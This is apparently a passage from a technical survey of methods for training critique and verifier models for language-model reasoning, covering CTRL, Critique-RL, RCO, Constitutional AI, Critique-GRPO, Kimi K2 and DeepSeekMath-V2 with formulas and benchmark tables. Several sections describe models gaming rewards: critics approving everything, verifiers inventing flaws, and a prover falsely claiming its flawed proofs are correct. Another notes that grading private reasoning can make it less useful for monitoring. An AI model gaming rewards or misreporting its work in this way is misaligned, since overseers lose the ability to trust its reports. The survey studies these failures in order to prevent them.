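| Untrained model (self-critique) | 2.30% | 1.82% | 8.36% |
| After imitation | 3.52% | 3.03% | 8.36% |
| GPT-4o | 4.85% | 2.06% | 10.67% |
| CTRL | 4.73% | 0.85% | 11.76% |

Self-critique barely helped, because it broke nearly a quarter of the programs that had been correct. CTRL fixed about as many programs as GPT-4o did, but scored higher because it broke fewer. An untrained model that could see the test results matched CTRL's 11.76%, so training helped about as much as access to the tests.

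After five rounds of critique and revision, CTRL reached 16.24%, compared with 12.48% for GPT-4o's critiques and 9.21% for self-critique. The paper's headline gain of 106.1% is the increase to 16.24% from a low base of about 7.9%. One round of CTRL added 2.7 points on LiveCodeBench and 1.0 point on MBPP+, which are easier benchmarks.

CTRL's critiques could also help a stronger model. They raised GPT-4o's score on CodeContests from 20.61% to 23.03%, while GPT-4o's own critiques raised it only to 20.97%. On LiveCodeBench, CTRL raised GPT-4o's score from 32.32% to 33.39%, but the untrained version of the same critique model raised it to 35.36%. The evidence that a weaker model can guide a stronger one therefore comes mostly from CodeContests.

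The revision reward may do little to teach the critique model to judge whether a program is correct. The model's F1 score for judging correctness, averaged over right and wrong programs, rose from 61.2% to 68.6% during imitation, when the hints showed it which programs had failed. Reinforcement learning then added only half a point, because the score rose for one group and fell for the other.

### Too cautious or too eager

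Xi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Critique-RL*, found the same pattern and made it the starting point for a new method. They trained a 3-billion-parameter critique model on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, with three different rewards. Let $r(y)$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, with $y_0$ as the original answer and $y_1$ as the revision. Two of the rewards are

$$R_{\text{refine}} = r(y_1) \qquad R_{\Delta} = r(y_1) - r(y_0)$$

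and the other pays extra for repairs:

$$R_{\text{correction}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if a wrong answer became right}\\ 0.2 & \text{if a right answer stayed right}\\ 0 & \text{if the revision is wrong}\end{cases}$$

Critique models trained with $R_{\text{refine}}$ or $R_{\Delta}$ mostly encouraged the answering model to change nothing, so their critiques turned fewer right answers into wrong ones but corrected no more of the wrong ones. Training with $R_{\text{correction}}$ led to more corrections, but the critiques still turned right answers into wrong ones. Each of the three rewards made the critique model better at judging either right answers or wrong ones and worse at judging the other kind, so none improved discrimination overall.

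The invented example shows how $R_{\text{correction}}$ can favor the worse critique model. The model that faults everything gets 20 points for its repairs and 0.2 for each of the 45 right answers it left intact, a total of 29. The selective model gets 15 points for its repairs and 0.2 for each of the 58 right answers it left intact, a total of 26.6. It earns less even though its final accuracy is 8 percentage points higher.

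$R_{\text{refine}}$ doesn't have this fault, as it would give the two critique models rewards of 65 and 73. But it can still discourage criticism from a model that hasn't yet learned to tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose 80 of 100 answers are right, and faulting an answer repairs half of the wrong ones and spoils a quarter of the right ones, as before. Faulting everything then leaves 70 right answers, while approving everything leaves 80. Until the critique model learns the difference, approving everything earns the highest reward, and a model that does so gets little practice at repairs. Xi and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, that these rewards depend on the answering model's output and never directly measure the critique model's judgement.

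$R_{\Delta}$ had much the same effect as $R_{\text{refine}}$, as one would expect. The original answer is fixed before the critique model writes anything, so subtracting $r(y_0)$ doesn't change which critique of that answer gets the highest reward.

### Critique-RL: discrimination first

Critique-RL therefore rewards the judgement itself. Each critique judges every step of a solution and then the final answer. In the first stage, the reward is

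$$R_{\text{dis}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the judgement of the final answer is correct}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The second stage adds the revision while keeping some of the reward for discrimination:

$$R = r(y_1) + \beta_1 R_{\text{dis}}$$

With $\beta_1$ at 0.2, a critique that finds a real error and leads to a right answer earns 1.2. If the critique finds the error but the revision fails, it earns 0.2. If the critique faults a right answer and the answering model keeps that answer, it earns 1. A KL penalty in the second stage keeps the critique model close to its first-stage behavior.

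The answering model learned from examples to answer and revise, and was then frozen. The critique model began by imitating 6,000 critiques. The researchers compared Critique-RL with imitation alone and with two methods that reward only the revision, CTRL and the older Retroformer, which uses PPO. The table gives results for 7-billion-parameter models. MATH contains competition problems, and AQuA contains multiple-choice questions.

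| Critique model | Accuracy, MATH | Accuracy, GSM8K | Accuracy, AQuA | Discrimination, MATH | Discrimination, GSM8K | Discrimination, AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | 75.7% | 63.4% | – | – | – |
| Imitation | 51.8% | 78.8% | 59.5% | 67.6% | 79.4% | 68.7% |
| Retroformer | 52.3% | 80.8% | 63.4% | 68.0% | 77.1% | 70.6% |
| CTRL | 53.9% | 81.4% | 65.0% | 71.4% | 83.4% | 71.7% |
| Critique-RL | 58.4% | 87.7% | 65.8% | 85.2% | 90.4% | 78.1% |

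With Critique-RL, accuracy averaged 9.0 points higher than with no critique and 3.9 points higher than with CTRL. On two tests not used in training, it led CTRL by 4.6 and 0.3 points. With Llama 3.2 3B in place of the Qwen models, the lead on GSM8K was only 0.8 points, so the benefit varies a great deal.

Removing parts of the method shows that neither ability is enough alone. In these tests, which used the 3-billion-parameter model on MATH, imitation gave 44.2% accuracy and 66.5% discrimination.

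| Version | Accuracy after revision | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 48.6% | 82.8% |
| First stage only | 45.9% | 78.7% |
| Second stage only | 47.6% | 79.7% |
| No discrimination reward or KL penalty in the second stage | 47.3% | 77.7% |
| $R_{\Delta}$ for the revision | 48.2% | 82.6% |
| $R_{\text{correction}}$ for the revision | 47.7% | 82.0% |

The first stage alone raised discrimination by 12 points but accuracy by less than 2. Skipping it lowered accuracy by only 1 point, since the second stage rewards discrimination too, though a gap that small may be partly due to chance. $R_{\Delta}$ and $R_{\text{refine}}$ favour the same critiques, yet the versions using them differ by 0.4 points here and by 2.8 points on AQuA.

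### Why better judgement gives better repairs

Critique-RL's lead over CTRL does not seem to come only from leaving more right answers alone. Xi and colleagues tested both methods with a perfect checker deciding which answers to revise, so the critique model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones no longer mattered. On MATH, CTRL rose from 53.9% to 57.6% and Critique-RL from 58.4% to 63.1%. The checker should have removed the lead if it came only from protecting right answers, but the lead grew from 4.5 points to 5.5. It also grew on GSM8K and AQuA, and at both model sizes.

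So training in discrimination must have also made the critiques more helpful. This is plausible because a model that judges each step of a solution gets practice in finding the step that went wrong, which the answering model needs to know to repair the solution.

Critique-RL's critique model remained poor at telling right answers from wrong ones on hard problems. On AIME 2024 the answering model was right only 12% of the time, so a critique model that faulted every answer would have judged 88% of them correctly. The trained critique model judged 53% correctly, so at least a third of all the answers were wrong but approved. The answering model's accuracy rose from 12.0% to 13.8%.

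Critique-RL's 7-billion-parameter critique model raised the accuracy of a much stronger answering model, Qwen2.5-72B, from 79.1% to 80.3% on 500 MATH problems. CTRL raised it to 79.4%. CTRL also judged 79.4% of the answers correctly, about what it would have scored by approving all of them, while Critique-RL judged 89.2% correctly.

### RCO: the share of revisions that a judge prefers

A conversation or a summary has no right answer to check. Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, replace the check with a preference. For each critique $c$, the answering model writes $M$ revisions, and a language model compares each revision $y_j$ with the original answer $y_0$. The critique's reward is its *utility*:

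$$\text{CU}(c) \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\text{PS}(y_j,y_0)$$

The preference score PS is 1 if the judge prefers the revision, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it prefers the original. Comparing each of five revisions with the original in both orders gives ten judgements. If six favour the revision, two are ties and two favour the original, the utility is 0.7.

This method, called RCO, trains on stored critiques, four per answer. It aims for a critique model $p^*$ that raises the probability of useful critiques relative to the starting model $p$:

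$$p^*(c) \propto p(c)\,e^{\text{CU}(c)/\beta}$$

With $\beta$ at 0.5, for example, the training target is for a critique with a utility of 0.9 to become about 2.2 times as likely as before, relative to one with a utility of 0.5. The loss is the squared error between the trained model's log-probabilities and this target, so it depends on the size of a difference in utility as well as its direction.

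Yu and colleagues covered dialogue, summarisation, question answering, mathematics and code. Qwen2.5-72B judged the revisions during training, and GPT-4 judged them during testing. The most informative baseline, DPCO, trains on the same critiques, but its judge picks the better of two critiques without looking at any revision. The table gives average results for five answering models. The critique model is Llama 3 8B unless stated otherwise.

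| Critique from | Utility, GPT-4 as judge | GSM8K | MATH | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 75.8% | 58.1% | 25.4% | 69.7% |
| DPCO | 72.9% | 60.8% | 21.9% | 65.6% |
| RCO | 84.3% | 71.0% | 32.3% | 77.6% |
| Llama 3 70B, untrained | 82.2% | 76.1% | 36.9% | 77.1% |

RCO also had a higher overall utility than DPCO with each of the other four critique models. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because DPCO uses a different loss and learns only which critique won. The last row also gives a reason to be cautious about the measure. GPT-4 slightly favoured the revisions made with RCO's critiques over those made with the 70-billion-parameter model's, but the larger model's critiques led to more right answers on both mathematics tests.

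Training with GPT-4o or even the critique model itself as the judge gave results close to those with Qwen. Only PairRM, the least accurate judge tested, did clearly worse. This comparison would not reveal a bias that all the judges share.

### Critiques people like and critiques that work

CriticGPT learned from people's ratings of critiques. RCO's human evaluation suggests that such ratings don't reliably show whether a critique helps improve an answer. On question answering, people preferred DPCO's critiques to RCO's by 40.0% to 32.5%, but they preferred the revisions made with RCO's critiques by 47.5% to 37.5%. Each task had only 40 answers, so a difference this small on one task is weak evidence. Across all 200 answers, RCO led DPCO by 8.5 points for critiques and 20.5 for revisions. Evaluators found DPCO's critiques thorough, but the suggestions in them were often vague.

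In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (August 2026) tested the critique's contribution separately from the answering model's. On a set of writing tasks, they kept the answer and the answering model fixed and used a larger critique model. A judge rated the larger model's critiques more highly, but on average the revisions followed them barely more closely and improved the answers barely more. When they instead kept the critique fixed and had a larger model revise, the revisions followed the critique more closely and improved the answers more.

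They also argue that a better revision doesn't prove the critique was useful. A critique might object only to the name `n_lists`, and the answering model might fix the shared list while rereading its code. The tests would then pass, and the critique would earn a full reward. With many revisions per critique this would matter little, because fixes the critique didn't prompt would raise the scores of all critiques of the same program about equally. RCO samples five revisions per critique, but CTRL samples only one.

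Kim and colleagues train critique models with a reward called TAIScore. A language model reads the request, the answer, the critique and the revision together. It rates whether the critique names a real weakness, whether the revision follows the critique, whether the targeted aspect improved and whether everything still fits the request. Its final score, from 1 to 10, is the reward. On creative writing and research reports, an 8-billion-parameter critique model trained this way beat a 120-billion-parameter model without this training. It also beat versions rewarded only for the quality of the revision or only for the quality of the critique. The reward depends on one model's judgment of whether the critique caused the improvement, which could be wrong.

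Some correct answers become wrong because the answering model accepts a bad critique. *ReCrit* (2026) trains the answering model on science questions with critical, neutral or supportive feedback chosen at random. Its reward distinguishes between changing a right answer to a wrong one and being wrong throughout, which a reward based only on the final answer can't do.

### Using the critique model as a judge

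A critique model that can tell right answers from wrong ones could also serve as a generative reward model in RLHF. Xie and colleagues tested CTRL on JudgeBench's pairs of GPT-4o answers. CTRL wrote several critiques of each answer, and they chose the answer it called correct more often. This picked the right answer in 64.3% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The score was close to those of stronger general models of the time, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although CTRL was trained only on code.

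RCO raised RewardBench accuracy by 4 to 8 points for all five of its critique models, without training them on that task, while DPCO lowered it for two of them. But the best RCO model scored 77.6%, far below the 92.5% of the 8-billion-parameter scalar model in RM-R1's comparison. Neither study used its critique model to tune a policy, and RewardBench scores have been a poor guide to how well the tuned policy performs.

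### From a better revision to a better policy

CTRL, RCO and Critique-RL don't change the answering model, whereas RLHF is supposed to change what the policy writes without help. Their answers improve only when the critique model is used, and every request then needs a critique and a revision as well as a first answer.

An earlier version of *Critique-RL* (2025) compares the two approaches on MATH with a 7-billion-parameter model. Reinforcement learning on the answering model itself reached 49.8%, or 56.8% with a majority vote over 12 answers, while Critique-RL reached 58.4%. But a critique model trained only by imitation led to 51.8%, so part of the advantage comes from having a second attempt. SCoRe, which trains one model to correct its own answers, reached 56.5%, less than 2 points below Critique-RL.

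Most of this evidence also depends on a rule that decides what is right. Critique-RL needs the rule twice, to check the revision and to check the critique model's judgement. Xi and colleagues tried the method on news summaries, where no such rule exists, and had a scalar reward model supply both signals. The critique model now gives each summary a score $f$ from 1 to 10, and the reward for discrimination depends on how close this is to the reward model's score $r$ on the same scale:

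$$R_{\text{dis}} = \max\left(0,\ 1-\frac{|f-r|}{\delta}\right)$$

If the permitted error $\delta$ is 2, a critique model that gives a score of 7 when the reward model gives 6 earns a reward of 0.5. Training cut the critique model's average error from 2.77 points to 0.98. The reward model's raw score for the summaries was 19.69 without critiques, 19.94 with an untrained critique model and 20.81 with Critique-RL.

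The summarization setting is the closest to RLHF, and the same reward model both trained the critique model and measured the result. If the reward model favours long summaries, the critique model learns to recommend more length and rate long summaries as good, and the measured score rises. "Discrimination" in this experiment means agreement with the reward model, including its mistakes. A test with human readers or a different reward model would show how much of the gain is real.

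A frozen answering model also limits what any critique model can achieve. *Verify Less, Evolve More* (2026), which uses critique models to choose among ideas for machine-learning research, points out that selection is limited to the ideas the policy can propose. It therefore also uses the critique model's predictions as a reward for training the policy. Kim and colleagues instead alternate between updating the critique model and updating the answering model on its own successful revisions. This raised a Qwen3-8B model's score on WritingBench, a set of writing tasks, from 72.3 to 76.7, and did better than training the critique model alone.

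## Training the policy on critiques, including its own

Training can also use critiques to improve the answers that the policy writes unaided. The policy can learn to imitate answers that a model revised after a critique. A model can replace people in making the comparisons used in RLHF. Reinforcement learning can also include revised answers alongside the policy's own attempts. In each case, the critic can be the policy itself.

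### Constitutional AI

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) combined imitation with comparisons made by a model to train a harmless assistant at Anthropic, the developer of Claude. People still compared answers for helpfulness, but the researchers replaced human labels of harmfulness with 16 written principles, the "constitution".

The process starts with a model that RLHF has made helpful but not harmless. When asked for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, it recommends a fictitious hacking app. The researchers ask it to say what is harmful or illegal in that answer, and it writes that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. When asked to rewrite the answer, it advises against hacking. The model critiques and revises its answer to each prompt four times, with a principle drawn at random each time.

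A pretrained model then learns to imitate the revisions from all four rounds, about 730,000 in total, along with ordinary helpful answers. The training text contains the original prompt and the revised answer but no critique, so the model learns to give answers like the revised ones straight away.

In the next stage, this model writes two answers to each harmful prompt. Another language model reads both, along with one of the principles, and picks the less harmful answer. A reward model learns from 182,831 of these comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. The remaining steps are the same as in ordinary RLHF.

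The labels are probabilities, which determine how far apart training pushes the scores of the two answers. The labelling model was more accurate when it reasoned in writing first, but it then put nearly all its probability on one answer. A label of 99% pushes the scores 4.6 apart, and policies trained on such labels gave more extreme answers. Bai and colleagues therefore kept these labels between 40% and 60%, which limits the target gap to 0.41.

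Crowdworkers judged the resulting policy more harmless than one trained on human harmlessness labels, but the comparison was biased towards the new method. The crowdworkers were told to prefer an answer that explains its objections over an evasive one if both were equally harmless. The human labels came from an earlier project without that instruction, and Bai and colleagues think they rewarded evasion. Human labels collected under the new instruction might have worked as well as the model's.

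Training for too long caused over-optimisation here too. Some policies became too harsh or told users they were "valid, valued, and cared for" in most replies to hostile prompts.

### Revising with and without a critique

Bai and colleagues also had models revise their answers without writing a critique first. Smaller models' revisions were more harmless when they wrote a critique first. For large models, up to 52 billion parameters, the critique made almost no difference. The harmlessness scores came from a reward model trained on human comparisons, and Bai and colleagues warn that such scores become less reliable as they rise.

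The largest model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but its revisions were generally less harmful than the original answers. Bai and colleagues kept the critiques mainly because critiques might make the model's reasoning easier to follow.

The critique may have added so little because the revision request was to remove harmful, unethical or illegal content, which a large model can usually recognise without further help. Asking a model to remove the errors from a mathematical solution, by contrast, doesn't show it where they are.

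*Reward Engine* (2026), citing work by Stechly and colleagues, notes that simply prompting a model again can account for gains credited to critique. A second attempt without a critique is therefore an important control.

### Critique-GRPO: learning from answers the policy didn't find

GRPO learns nothing from a question when every answer in the group is wrong. In *Critique-GRPO*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with GRPO and found that it still failed all four attempts at 29% of its training questions. Neither longer training nor eight times as many questions raised its accuracy much.

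They gave the model its failed answers again with one of three kinds of feedback:

| Feedback | Wrong answers repaired | Failed questions with at least one repair |
|---|---|---|
| "The generated solution is incorrect" | 2.1% | 7.1% |
| The same, plus the right final answer | 2.0% | 6.9% |
| Step-by-step critique by GPT-4o | 36.5% | 55.4% |

The final answer alone did not help. The published example of a GPT-4o critique outlines a correct approach as well as locating errors, so some of the repairs may come from teaching the policy a method. The 36.5% repair rate covers only the 60% of wrong answers for which GPT-4o produced a usable critique.

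Critique-GRPO uses such repairs in training. The policy writes seven answers to a question. If all are wrong, the policy revises them using critiques, and Critique-GRPO adds one revision to the group, preferably a correct one. With advantages computed as in Dr. GRPO, one correct revision among seven failures gets an advantage of 0.875, and each failure gets −0.125. If no revision is correct, the question still contributes nothing to the policy update.

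The policy wrote the revision with a critique in front of it, but training treats the revision as an answer to the question alone. Some of its tokens may be very unlikely without the critique. For the revision, Zhang and colleagues therefore replace PPO's probability ratio with

$$\rho = \frac{p}{p+0.1}$$

where $p$ is the token's current probability given only the question and the preceding text. The gradient of the token's log-probability then has a weight of $0.1p/(p+0.1)^2$. That is 0.25 for a token with a probability of 0.1, about 0.09 at 0.9 and 0.08 at 0.01. If the ratio were simply $p$, the weights would be 0.1, 0.9 and 0.01, and training would mostly reinforce tokens the policy already favoured.

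The KL penalty was also removed so that the policy could move further towards successful revisions. Increasing the share of revisions in each group made the policy's output suddenly more random and lowered its accuracy.

### How much the critiques add

Zhang and colleagues tested the policies on eight sets of questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge. Two of these are very small, AIME 2024 with 30 problems and AMC 2023 with 40, so the table also gives averages that exclude them.

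| Training | Qwen2.5 7B, all eight | Qwen2.5 7B, six larger | Qwen3 8B, all eight | Qwen3 8B, six larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 41.2% | 45.0% | 63.8% | 62.9% |
| Dr. GRPO | 42.7% | 48.0% | 64.5% | 63.3% |
| Critique-GRPO, told "incorrect" | 44.6% | 48.1% | 66.0% | 63.3% |
| Critique-GRPO, right answer added | 45.3% | 48.3% | 66.3% | 64.4% |
| Critique-GRPO, full critique | 47.1% | 49.0% | 68.3% | 65.0% |

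The paper's headline gains of 15.0 to 21.6 points compare the trained Qwen models with the same models before any of this training. Training with full critiques beat Dr. GRPO, the closest baseline, by 4.4 and 3.8 points over all eight tests, but by only 1.0 and 1.7 points over the six larger ones. The rest of the lead came from the two smaller tests, which together contain 70 contest problems.

Telling the policy only that its answer was wrong is close to asking it to try again. On the larger tests, a full critique made a difference and this minimal feedback did not, so the content of the critique probably matters, although its effect is much smaller than the headline result.

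How the policy learned from a revision mattered at least as much. For the 7-billion-parameter model, adding one randomly chosen revision per group raised the average score on eight tests by 0.6 points, preferring correct revisions added another 0.7, and the new probability ratio added 3.1. Training the model to imitate correct revisions without reinforcement learning gave an average of only 35.2%, well below GRPO's.

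Critiques from DeepCritic-7B, a small model trained to criticise mathematics, led to an average of 48.0%, slightly above the 47.1% with GPT-4o's critiques, so a large critique model was not essential. Making GPT-4o's critiques three times as long lowered the average to 46.0%. When the researchers swapped "correct" and "incorrect" in the critiques' conclusions, training became unstable and performance fell, which is further evidence that the policy was using the content of the critiques.

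### The policy as its own critic

The Qwen3 policy could also write its own critiques. With the reference answer in its prompt, it did about as well as with GPT-4o's critiques, averaging 68.1% on all eight tests and 65.0% on the six larger ones. In another run, it judged its own answers without the reference and averaged 66.1% and 64.7%, both still above Dr. GRPO's averages.

In CTRL's tests, by contrast, an untrained model's critiques of its own programs barely helped. When a self-critique guides a revision for a user, one false alarm can ruin a finished answer. In training, random mistakes in the model's judgements partly cancel over thousands of questions, provided it judges correctly more often than not, but mistakes it makes consistently don't cancel.

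### Kimi K2: a critic corrected on checkable tasks

The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes one way to limit such mistakes. K2, a model with about a trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, acts as both policy and critic on tasks that no rule can check, such as creative writing. It writes several answers, then ranks them by comparing pairs against rubrics. Some rubrics express general values, and others target known ways of exploiting the reward. Moonshot's staff wrote further rubrics for particular kinds of request.

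K2 first learned to judge from preference data during supervised fine-tuning. During reinforcement learning, Moonshot keeps updating the critic on K2's latest answers to tasks with verifiable rewards. If the critic has developed a bias toward compact code and chooses a function that uses `[[]] * n`, a test that changes one list shows that the choice was wrong. Because the answers are recent, the critic also trains on whatever the policy has newly learned to write.

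Moonshot expects better judgement on these tasks to carry over to subjective ones. Some of it might, because a critic that failed to notice the shared list may learn to check what an answer does instead of how it looks. But a programming test can't determine whether a reply to someone panicking about a presentation should be curt or kind. The report says the whole process improved creative writing and understanding of users' intent, but its account of the method includes no comparison with a critic left unchanged.

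For requests with explicit instructions, Moonshot added a separate check for answers that falsely claim to have followed an instruction, such as an advertisement labelled "Under 100 Characters" that runs over the limit.

### DeepSeekMath-V2: checking the verifier

A rule can compare final answers, but it can't tell whether a proof written in ordinary language is sound. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a verifier for this. It reads a problem and a proof, lists the flaws it finds and gives a score of 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or gaps, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. Mathematicians scored a sample of proofs to train it. If they gave a proof $s$ and the verifier gave $s'$, the verifier's reward was

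$$R_{\text{score}} = 1-|s'-s|$$

This reward leaves room for spurious correctness. The verifier can give a flawed proof the right score, list flaws that don't exist and still earn the full reward. Mathematicians therefore graded some of the verifier's analyses too, and Shao and colleagues trained a *meta-verifier*, a kind of meta-judge, on those grades. It checks whether the listed flaws are real and whether they justify the score. The verifier's reward became

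$$R_V = R_{\text{format}}\times R_{\text{score}}\times R_{\text{meta}}$$

where $R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the output has the required form and $R_{\text{meta}}$ is the meta-verifier's grade of 0, 0.5 or 1. Take a proof that deserves 0.5. A verifier that gives it 0.5 because of an invented flaw would have earned 1 under the old reward and now earns 0. One that finds the real flaw but judges it too harshly, with a score of 0, earns 0.5.

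On proofs held out from training, the average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scores were as accurate as before. However, the meta-verifier both rated the quality and supplied the reward, so some of the increase may reflect analyses that suit the meta-verifier better without being sounder. New grades from the mathematicians would have been a stronger test.

The result comes close to a comparison of two equally accurate judges whose critiques differ in soundness, which is missing from the research on spurious correctness. But Shao and colleagues don't report training a policy against each version of the verifier, so the effect of sounder critiques on the policy is unknown.

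### Rewarding honest self-assessment

The policy in this system, the *prover*, writes a proof and then an analysis of it in the verifier's format. It needed training to judge its own proofs accurately. When Shao and colleagues first prompted a prover to do both in one response, it tended to claim that its proof was correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. The prover could repair a proof after the verifier criticised it, so a lack of mathematical ability doesn't fully explain the failure.

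They gave the prover a combined reward:

$$R = R_{\text{format}}\left(0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1-|s'-s|)\,m\right)$$

Here $s$ is the verifier's score for the proof, $s'$ is the prover's own score, and $m$ is the grade for the prover's analysis. The table covers the case where the format is right and the analysis gets the best grade, $m = 1$.

| Verifier's score | Prover's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
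| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The prover gets a higher reward for admitting a fatal flaw than for denying it, and a much higher reward for repairing it. The reward therefore encourages the prover to look for mistakes before it submits the proof.

The reward doesn't always favour an honest statement of doubt. Suppose a prover's proof has a 60% chance of scoring 1 and a 40% chance of scoring 0. If its analysis gets the same grade either way, the prover earns an average of 0.144 for its self-assessment by claiming a score of 1, but 0.12 by claiming 0.5. GenAC's squared-error reward, in contrast, is highest when the model states its true chance of success.

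The trained prover could use its own assessments. On problems shortlisted for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it made 32 separate attempts at each problem and revised each proof up to seven times. The proofs that the prover scored highest were much better than average, according to the verifier.

The prover submits its analysis as part of the answer, but grading a model's private reasoning carries a different risk. A policy rewarded for how its reasoning looks may learn to write reasoning that is less useful for monitoring it. OpenAI analyzed runs in which grading models accidentally had access to private reasoning, and Redwood Research mostly agrees with that analysis in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

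### Shared blind spots

In each round of DeepSeekMath-V2's training, the prover starts from the verifier, and the next verifier starts from a model that combines the abilities of both. The prover and verifier may therefore miss the same kinds of flaws.

When a model judges its own outputs, a blind spot doesn't necessarily make the policy worse, but a preference for the wrong feature can. Suppose the model doesn't detect the bug caused by `[[]] * n`, which repeats one list instead of creating n separate ones. It writes two correct functions and two buggy ones and gives all four a reward of 1. Every advantage is zero, so training neither removes the bug nor makes it more common. If the model also rates the buggy version as more elegant and gives it 1.2, the buggy functions have an advantage of 0.1 and the correct ones −0.1, so training makes the bug more common.

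However, a blind spot can spread through the verifier's own training data. Shao and colleagues let the verifier label new proofs automatically. It analyses each proof several times, and meta-verification checks every analysis that reports a flaw. If enough of the analyses that give the lowest score pass the check, the proof gets that score. If the checks confirm no flaw, the proof gets a 1. This process replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds. Shao and colleagues say the labels agreed well with experts' judgements but give no figure. If every analysis misses a proof's flaws, the proof gets a 1, which trains the next verifier to accept similar proofs.

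More analyses help only with the kinds of flaw that the verifier sometimes detects. If each analysis independently has a 10% chance of detecting a flaw, the chance that 64 analyses all miss it is about 0.1%.

For its hardest tests, the finished system kept revising a pool of proofs until one passed all 64 analyses or it reached 16 rounds. Mathematicians then graded the highest-scoring proofs as an outside check. They judged that the system had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad, and gave it 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest where the best human score was 90. The verifier can't have had severe blind spots on problems like these, but it may do worse on mathematics less similar to the contest problems used in training.

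### Favouring its own style

A model might also rate its own answers higher because they match its writing style. Much of this bias would cancel during reinforcement learning because K2 compares only answers that K2 wrote, and in GRPO, adding the same bonus to every answer in a group doesn't change their advantages.

The bias can still affect the policy when some of its answers are more typical of its style than others, because training then favours the typical ones. It also matters when the policy's answer competes with one from another model, as in Lai and colleagues' experiments, where a judge compared the policy's answers with fixed references. *Reward Engine* notes that judges react to presentation and answer order, so a reaction to familiar style is plausible. Neither Moonshot's account of its critic nor Shao and colleagues' experiments measure this reaction.

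Self-preference can distort comparisons between models even if it does no harm in training. On 91 of its own problems, DeepSeek used its verifier to grade proofs by DeepSeekMath-V2, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and its own model scored highest in every branch of mathematics. Human grades on a separate test, IMO-ProofBench, give some support for DeepSeekMath-V2's strength. It beat every other model on the easier half, including the version of Google DeepMind's Deep Think that had reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad, and was competitive with that version on the harder half. But DeepSeek's own experts graded its proofs, while the benchmark's creators graded the other models', so differences between graders could account for some of the gap.

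### Training the judge and the policy together

Learning to judge can also make a model better at solving problems. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), a model writes solutions, a rule labels them right or wrong, and the same model is rewarded for judging them correctly. Training on judging alone improved its solutions, and combining this with ordinary training on the problems improved them further. Every label depended on a reference answer rather than the model's own opinion of its work. Kim and colleagues' alternating training also improved the policy, but it relied on a language model's judgement instead of reference answers.

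Other researchers in 2026 are changing the criteria as the system improves. *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026) updates rubrics alongside the software that surrounds an AI agent. It instructs its judge to assess each criterion without guessing whether the agent succeeded overall, and to quote the step that broke the criterion. The first instruction should make a good result less likely to hide a bad step, and the quotation lets a person check the judge's finding.

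If the judge keeps changing, a rising reward is harder to interpret, because the policy may have improved or the judge may have started scoring more leniently. *Reward Engine* therefore keeps the reward fixed while it is in use. Before that, the system tests the reward on counterexamples and repairs the faults it finds, accepting each repair only after rechecking the reward on all the cases collected so far. However, a fixed reward gives the policy more time to learn to exploit any fault that the counterexamples missed.
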